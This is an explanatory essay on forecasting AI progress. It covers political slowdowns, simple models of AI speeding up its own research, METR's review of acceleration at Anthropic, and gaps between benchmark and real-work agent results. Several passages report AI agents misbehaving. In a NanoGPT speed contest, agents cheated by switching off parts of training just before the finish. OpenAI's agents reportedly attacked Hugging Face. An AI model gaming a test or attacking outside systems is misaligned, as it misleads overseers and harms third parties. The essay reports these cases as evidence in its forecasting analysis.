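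A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one of what will happen if nobody intervenes and one of how likely people are to intervene. If people do intervene, the first forecast is hard to score, but companies or countries that the intervention didn't reach can still provide a comparison, as they did in 2000.

People use steep AI forecasts to argue both for slower development and for lighter rules. Amodei argued for a slower pace in September, warning that misaligned AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

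### Slower releases and slower development

Rules can delay either the release of a finished model or work on the next one. Holding back finished models flattens the public trend, but developers can still use those models to build better ones. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons nearly double in four months, so a forecast based only on released models could underestimate the best model's time horizon by almost half.

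A slowdown in development can also be invisible in the public record. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January but still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Any gap in the record would appear in 2027.

The table gives rough estimates of what the responses of 2026 do to AI trends.

| Response | What it slows | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Export order on two Anthropic models | Release | 19 days, once |
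| Government access before release | Release | Up to 30 days, without adding up |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Almost nothing directly | Days at most |
| Local limits on data centers | Compute | Under a month in 2027, possibly more later |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | Development at one company | Six weeks or more |
| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | Development | 18 to 26 days per generation at first |
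| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | None so far |

The Commerce Department withdrew its order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day. The interruption does not show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the index dates a model by its first release. DW reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a longer interruption might have slowed research as well.

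Ten days before that order, Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A fixed review period moves the trend line to the right without changing its slope. With a 131-day doubling time, releasing every model 30 days late would keep the record among public models about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. If a company's own safety tests already take a month, the review may add no delay.

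The state laws mostly require disclosure. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The laws may have a larger indirect effect, because they will make more incidents public, and incidents can set off much stronger responses.

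### Local limits on data centers

Estimates of the value of blocked data center projects vary widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The same group counted $68 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). For third-quarter cancellations, the research service Heatmap Pro's figure is about $130 billion (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026), while the firm Relae's is $64 billion (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). The losses are hard to add up partly because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

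All these totals exaggerate the effect on compute over the next year or two. Opponents usually defeat a project before it has permits, and the developer can often propose it again elsewhere. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared each active restriction with its records of individual projects and found that local moratoriums and New York's statewide pause would together delay only about 2.3 of the 38 gigawatts of US capacity due in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, 2026). Most moratoriums only stop officials from accepting new applications, and 22 of the 38 gigawatts are already under construction. Michigan's 45 moratoriums affect almost none of the planned capacity.

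The delayed share is about 6%. Even if the whole world lost 6% of its new computing capacity, growth of 2.5-fold a year would make up the loss in about 25 days. But the audit leaves out Texas, where the governor told a state agency not to issue permits for data centers. The law firm Bracewell expects that pause to last until a review of the electric grid ends in mid-December.

Capacity planned for 2028 and later is at greater risk because much of it still needs permits. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some governments now restrict data centers before anyone proposes one. New York has paused state permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Maine's legislature came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In August, 75% of Americans polled said they would oppose a data center near their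 home. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) calls the backlash a crucial element in the Democrats' midterm victories.

Schrager argues in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will. This seems right while only a few states refuse, although moving a project still delays it. A national moratorium would leave developers nowhere to build in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for one, but until January 2029 it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. Trump has said that communities opposing data centers want to be "backwards and poor", so he is unlikely to sign it.

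### A waiting period between generations

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter somewhat raises the probability that a forecast should give to a later agreement.

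Amodei's November proposal is more specific, and came as METR was reporting faster progress at Anthropic. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block some training. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own.

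A 90-day wait would not delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Suppose that the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one did. In a wait of $w$ days, researchers do as much work as the new model would have let them do in $w/s$ days. The time they lose is

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If AI assistance caused all of the twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, and the company produced two generations in the year, each generation multiplied the speed of research by about 1.4. The table also includes a scenario in which each generation triples the speed.

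| Length of wait | Time lost per generation if $s = 1.4$ | If $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 days | 9 days |
| 60 days | 18 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | 26 days | 60 days |

With a new generation every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would at first lengthen a 131-day doubling time to between 144 and 150 days. Progress that would have taken five years would take about six to nine months longer. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", and the wait alone would achieve that over five years only if each new model sped up research much more than it does now. The rule would then act as a self-correcting factor, since it costs more time as AI contributes more to research. (The formula assumes that building a new generation takes longer than the wait.)

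Weak enforcement could reduce the slowing effect. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as safety research. Outsiders also can't check when Anthropic had planned to start the postponed training run. However, the company told investors in an October filing about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

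### Pressures against slowing

Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but each falls behind its competitors if it slows down alone. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that at Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and that both he and Amodei said they couldn't do it by themselves.

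AI companies have since paused some of their work briefly. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, and later postponed its pretraining run. A company can apparently pause for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, but there is no evidence that it could do so for a year.

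Competition also limits how much one company's pause delays the best available model. If the leader is $\ell$ months ahead of the next company and pauses for $d$ months, the delay is only the smaller of $\ell$ and $d$. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So a halt in the United States alone, however long, would delay the world's best model by about a year at most. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models or can't get enough chips, and Amodei wants tighter export controls partly to make room for a slower pace. Any forecast that includes a three-year delay therefore needs to give a reason why China would slow down too.

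David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance but businesses with many small custom models can't. He prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

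Whether Sacks is right about costs depends on who has to comply. Much of his objection doesn't apply to New York's requirements, which cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it would apply to a rule covering every custom model. A rule can also slow large companies down even if it helps them. His objection matters to a forecast mainly because he advises the president, which makes a federal law less likely before 2029.

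### Entering political delays in a forecast

A forecaster can list possible political events and give each a probability and a delay. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a one-year delay, a 10% chance of a three-year delay and a 60% chance of none. The mean delay is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6 \text{ years}$$

but the median is zero, because no delay is the outcome more than half the time. Someone who was otherwise certain of a date would leave the central date alone and extend the late end of the range by three years. If the chance of a one-year delay rose from 30% to 45%, the median would jump from zero to a year.

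The date is uncertain even without politics, and adding the possible delays also moves the central date. The next table combines these delays with a bell-shaped distribution of dates.

| Uncertainty before adding delays (standard deviation) | Median moves later by | Late end of the range (95th percentile) moves later by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 years |
| Half a year | 5 months | 2.2 years |
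| Two years | 7 months | 1 year |

The probabilities should depend on how far away the milestone is. If a major intervention has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one is 27% over three years and 65% over ten. The yearly chance will also change with events such as the end of Trump's term. The list should also include events that would speed AI up, such as a government program to beat China, as negative delays.

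Delays can overlap. If a data center is already waiting two years for a grid connection, a one-year moratorium during that wait adds no further delay. Political delays also depend on the speed of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on whether companies can trust their monitoring of AI systems, and fast progress gives them less time to improve that monitoring. A forecaster who simulates many possible futures should therefore give the fastest ones a higher chance of delay, which makes very early dates less likely.

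## When AI speeds up AI research

Chip shortages, scarce training text and moratoriums all delay AI milestones. A forecaster who counts only these will predict dates that are too late if something else is speeding up progress. The main candidate is the loop in which each AI model helps researchers build the next one sooner. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their successors without people.

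Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that from 2023 the company's staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, and that by 2025 they had agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company says it has not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

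### A simple model of the loop

Whether the loop gathers speed or dies out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips, and let $R$ be all the research effort that has gone into improving it so far. Suppose each doubling of $R$ produces $r$ doublings of $A$:

$$A \propto R^{\,r}$$

Now suppose AI does all the research, so the amount of research done per month is proportional to $A$. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but AI gets through it twice as fast. So each doubling takes

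$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last. When $r$ is 2, each step needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. When $r$ is 0.5, each step needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is a straight line on a log scale.

This version assumes that research needs only labor. In practice researchers also need compute to test their ideas. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a formula in which the speed of research is proportional to

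$$(\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If compute is fixed, doubling the labor makes research only 1.46 times as fast ($2^{0.55}$). The table shows three doublings of software efficiency with and without this limit, assuming the first takes a year.

| $r$ | Months per doubling, if compute keeps up with labor | Months per doubling, if compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, then 8.5, then 6 | 12, then 11.6, then 11.2 |
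| 1 | 12, then 12, then 12 | 12, then 16, then 22 |
| 0.5 | 12, then 24, then 48 | 12, then 33, then 90 |

With $r$ at 2 and enough compute, the steps shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, so some limit would have to slow the loop before then. With fixed compute, progress speeds up only if $r$ exceeds $1/0.55$, or about 1.8.

A rough estimate of $r$ is close to 1. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year. If a developer's research compute grows fourfold a year and its research staff doubles, research effort grows 2.7-fold under Greenblatt's formula, and $r$ is $\ln 3/\ln 2.7$, or about 1.1. If staff grew by only half each year, $r$ would be 1.3, and if staff tripled, it would be 0.9. The exponents in the formula are guesses too, so this estimate can't show whether the true value is above or below 1. But all three results are well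 below 1.8, so the loop probably can't sustain itself for long without a growing supply of chips.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to passages quoted by thezvi, they received internal benchmark scores, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and counts of code, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that they did not test the unreleased models themselves.

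Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team had expected a speed-up this large to be hard to achieve, because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

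The evidence that the speed-up was more than a single jump comes largely from three internal models that finished training between July and October. In the spring, *Over eight months of progress in two* had noted that Claude Mythos Preview delivered about half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether the boost was temporary. The three later models continued the faster trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had itself published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models.

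The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess is that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Both can be true only if those other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, leaving the total about the same. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not have sustained it for a year. That is plausible,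 though a company can hire for a whole year or find several breakthroughs in a row. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though it accepts free use of their models. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on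 AI's share. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgment, much less certain than the finding that scores have risen faster.

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index is weighted toward tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI may matter more than it thought, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says it could instead have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind models' practical usefulness.

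Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has crossed that threshold.

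### Faster workers and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR found. According to The Indian Express, they said in informal polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

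Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that models improve 12 times as fast. If a share $s$ of a project becomes $u$ times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/u}$$

If half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting for training runs, coding 12 times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. But people can change what they work on once coding is faster. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tries far more ideas.

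Counts of code have a similar problem, but one METR researcher thinks they still imply a large effect. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that it merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, several standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. The assumption about usefulness is the weak point, because agents may write longer code than people do for the same job.

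Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers in early 2025. In a February 2026 progress report, it said that newer models do speed programmers up, but the size of the gain is unclear because some people refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw figures show.

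### More compute, more staff and catching up

A company can also speed up research by buying more of everything the research needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra research compute is counted. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from research compute.

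In Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli also uses, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale when labor and research compute rise by the same factor. If that 55% applied to everything METR attributes to AI, AI's own share of the speed-up would be $0.55 \times 80\%$, or 44%. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

Anthropic's spending offers a partial check. With an exponent of 0.45, the 4.9-fold yearly rise in its bill for training, research and internal use would by itself double the speed of research. But the company's total compute spending had already been growing about fourfold a year, and researchers need growing inputs to keep up a steady pace as the easy ideas run out. Only the growth beyond the old rate can explain an acceleration, and it would speed up research by a factor of only $(4.9/4)^{0.45}$, or about 1.1. The spending figures stop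 in June and combine training with research, so they can't refute Tadepalli, but they suggest that compute explains less of the acceleration than the 4.9-fold rise seems to imply.

This disagreement matters most if money or chips run short. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a gain of 0.9. If AI supplies 80% of that gain and every other contribution disappears, progress continues at about 1.7 times the old rate. If AI supplies 44%, as on Tadepalli's reading, it continues at about 1.4 times, so a shortage of compute removes more of the gain.

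Anthropic was also partly catching up. A company can improve quickly by adopting methods its competitors already use, without the industry's best models improving as fast. For example, if Anthropic had been progressing 25% more slowly than the leading models as a group, 1.9 times its earlier rate would be only about 1.4 times the group's rate. The 25% is illustrative, because nobody has published the comparison needed to measure it.

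A doubling of the growth rate does not prove that there is a self-reinforcing loop. The April 2024 jump in ECI growth, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts at 90%, was about as large as Anthropic's recent one. The growth rate did not keep rising afterward, so a forecast that it would double again every year would have been wrong.

### Testing AI agents as researchers

Tests in which AI agents work alone give much less impressive results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents received the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

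METR has also compared AI agents with human researchers by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending beyond which an agent becomes the more expensive way to make progress. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best agents had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, while people had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the contest. So agents were good value for roughly the first 1% of that amount. They mostly adjusted settings, and several times they cheated, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The most important human contributions were more fundamental. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives the example of Muon, a new training method that cut the time by 21% in one step.

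METR's test covered models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Developers have since replaced these with stronger models, so the low figure is a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026.

Agents could also help by choosing which experiments to run. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste, explains that someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same compute. Better choices would therefore make a fixed supply of chips less of a limit on the loop. In Greenblatt's formula, learning twice as much from each unit of compute would speed research up by a factor of $2^{0.45}$, or about 1.37.

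There is little evidence yet that models are better than people at choosing what research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test covers only choices between whole projects, and models may be better at choosing the next experiment within a project.

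OpenAI's account of its own research is also mixed. The Indian Express reports that the company says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. But Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the reliability of OpenAI's agents on long research tasks has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects monitoring to be a bottleneck, and the formula for a partly accelerated project shows how much this could limit the speedup. If people have to check the work and the checking takes 10% of a project's original time, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the agents become.

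These results are compatible with METR's study of Anthropic, where researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and make the important choices themselves. An agent that can't answer an open-ended research question alone can still help a person test twenty ideas in a week. But the loop compounds only if agents take over more of the work with each generation, and in these tests they were still far from doing open-ended research alone.

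### Extending a line fitted before October 2025

Suppose a trend fitted to data from before October 2025 puts some milestone five years away. The table shows how long reaching it would take under different readings of the evidence, ignoring delays from compute or politics.

| Reading | Speed compared with the old line | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up was a single jump, now over | 1 | 5 years |
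| It lasts one more year, then ends | 2, then 1 | 4 years |
| Low end of METR's range | 1.3 | 3.8 years |
| METR's central estimate, with no further change | 2 | 2.5 years |
| High end of METR's range | 3 | 1.7 years |
| The speed-up compounds | 2, then 4, then 8 | 1.6 years |

The last row assumes that every two years' worth of old progress doubles the speed again. The next two years' worth then takes one year, the two after that take six months, and the whole series finishes within two years. Cotra similarly writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Thezvi quotes another such forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

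These forecasts extend one doubling into an explosion, and the simple model supports them only if $r$ is well above 1 or compute keeps growing quickly. Compute is still growing quickly, and METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The early part of a forecaster's range should therefore allow for compounding.

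For software and other checkable tasks, 1.5 to 2 times the old rate seems a reasonable central assumption through 2027. The lower figure allows for some catching up. For work that only people can judge, the old rate is a better starting point, because METR's index hardly measures such work and agents do badly when experts grade their research. After 2028, the assumption depends on chips. Whitfill and colleagues, whose model leaves out AI speeding up AI research, expected slower compute growth to slow the rest of AI progress. Greenblatt's formula suggests that AI researchers could offset only part of that slowdown.

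A forecaster who fits a new line to the models of 2026 and then doubles its slope would count the faster progress twice, because the new data already include it. Results from public models will also help to show whether the rate of progress has doubled once or keeps increasing. If Anthropic's doubled rate of progress spread to the best public models, the ECI record would rise by about 28 points in 2027 and again in 2028, instead of the recent 14 a year. If the speed-up compounded, the gain in the second year would be much larger than in the first.

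## From capability to effects on work and the economy

A forecast of the ECI record or of METR's time horizon is a forecast of test results. To turn it into a forecast of jobs or economic output, a forecaster has to assume that models do as well at work as on tests, that the parts of a job AI can't do won't delay the rest, and that employers and customers will respond quickly.

### Test tasks and real work

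OpenAI's September 2026 report is the most detailed published record of how agents do at real work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. The success rate rose at several task lengths between January and July. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

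The November update gives rates for tasks that agents finished on their own.

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

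Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares how agents performed at Google and OpenAI with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. The benchmark figures come from converting a model's ECI score into an 80% time horizon, with each five points doubling the horizon. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes, while the benchmarks implied roughly six hours, 41 times longer. At OpenAI, the figures were about 16 minutes and roughly nine hours, a 33-fold gap. The gap is more than a hundredfold for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress.

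Naam's 16 minutes is higher than the figure from OpenAI's own data because he adjusted for failures caused by vague or impossible requests, or by faults in the tools that agents use. He says the overall conclusions don't depend much on this adjustment. It makes the comparison with METR fairer, since METR's tasks are well specified. Someone forecasting effects on work should probably use the unadjusted figure, because vague requests and broken tools are common in offices.

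### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap arises because the two sides count different people's time. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Naam reports estimates that someone who knows the project could be as much as ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, OpenAI's 33-fold gap would shrink to 3.3-fold. METR's trend, with its 131-day doubling time, would cover that in about seven and a half months.

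The remaining gap has more to do with the work itself. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks, goals can change partway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

The 33-fold gap is also a ratio of two uncertain estimates. ErnestScribbler thought METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would put the gap anywhere from 14-fold to 76-fold. The nine-hour benchmark figure was converted from an ECI score, not measured by timing the model on tasks.

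A large gap does less to a forecast than it seems to, as long as it stays the same size. If the real-work horizon is $G$ times shorter than the benchmark horizon and both double every $T$ days, real work reaches any given length later by

$$T \log_2 G$$

Naam acknowledges that a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. If each doubling takes 131 days, a 100-fold gap amounts to a delay of 2.4 years, and a 33-fold gap to 1.8 years.

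Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. We can roughly check this with the published success rates by assuming that every task took 2.8 hours in one of OpenAI's two groups and 5.7 hours in the other, the geometric midpoints, and drawing a logistic curve like METR's through the two points.

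| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real work tasks that agents can complete with 50% success has been growing nearly as fast as METR's time horizon, which doubles every 4.3 months, but the length they can complete with 80% success has hardly grown. If both results are right, agents now finish many more long tasks but are not much more dependable on short ones, so an employer who needs dependable work would see little of the progress measured at 50%.

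The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because the curve extends far below the two hours where the data begin. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be under eight months. Naam's estimate should be steadier because it draws on OpenAI's month-by-month charts, but June to October is only about as long as one doubling on METR's recent trend.

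The date depends heavily on who is right. The next table shows how long the 80% horizon would take to grow from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day.

| Doubling time on real work | Time to reach eight hours |
|---|---|
| 131 days (METR's rate since 2023) | 1.8 years |
| 196 days (METR's rate since 2019) | 2.6 years |
| 19 months (the rough fit above) | about 8 years |

### Researchers choose what to delegate

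METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine requests and 30% of difficult ones, and four in five requests are routine. The overall success rate is then 70%. If a better model succeeds at 85% and 40%, and researchers trust it with harder work so that half of their requests are difficult, the overall rate falls to 62.5% even though the model is better at both kinds of request.

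OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which supports this explanation for slow measured growth. But changes in what researchers delegate could also inflate measured growth. OpenAI warned that they may explain some of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People may have learned which requests suit an agent and stopped making the others. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to give old and new models the same sample of real requests.

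Measuring only whether agents succeed without help can also understate their usefulness. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. People evidently get a lot from agents that fail more than half the time on tasks of a few hours.

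The reason is that an attempt costs the researcher little if the result is easy to check. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, checking its work takes a share $c$ of the time the task would take by hand, and the person redoes every failure, the expected time is

$$c + (1 - p)$$

of the original. With $p$ at 46% and checking at 10%, the task takes 64% as long as before. If checking takes half as long as doing the task, the total is 104%, and delegating wastes time. Some OpenAI researchers complained that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it. Where only an expert's careful reading can reveal a mistake, a rising success rate may save nobody any time until it gets quite high.

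### The part of the job that AI leaves alone

Any job that AI only partly speeds up has the same limit as a partly accelerated research project. If AI makes 60% of a job ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest, 100 hours of work becomes 46, so the whole job is about 2.2 times faster.

The unaided part now takes 87% of the working time, so speeding up the rest further has little effect. If AI did its 60% of the work a thousand times faster instead of ten times, the project would still take just over 40 hours, and the overall speedup would rise only from 2.2 to 2.5 times. Someone who extrapolated from that hundredfold increase in capability would expect the project to go a hundred times faster, but it would go only about 15% faster.

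A forecaster should therefore ask how fast the share of the job that AI can do is growing.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job, if AI does its share 10 times faster | If 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times faster | 2.5 times faster |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

Each step down the table adds ten percentage points, but the last steps have by far the largest effect. Progress could look disappointing for years, then become rapid once AI handles the last few tasks. Extending a straight line through the first three rows would miss this change, while extrapolating from capability would exaggerate the early gains.

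AI leaves some work unaided for reasons other than its ability. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* gives the example of new drugs. AI can pick out promising compounds much faster than older methods, but clinical trials still involve recruiting patients, dosing them and waiting, and US regulators require people to review the application. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took eight, making the search ten times faster would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4. Better models would not shorten the eight years of testing unless regulators accepted a different kind of evidence.

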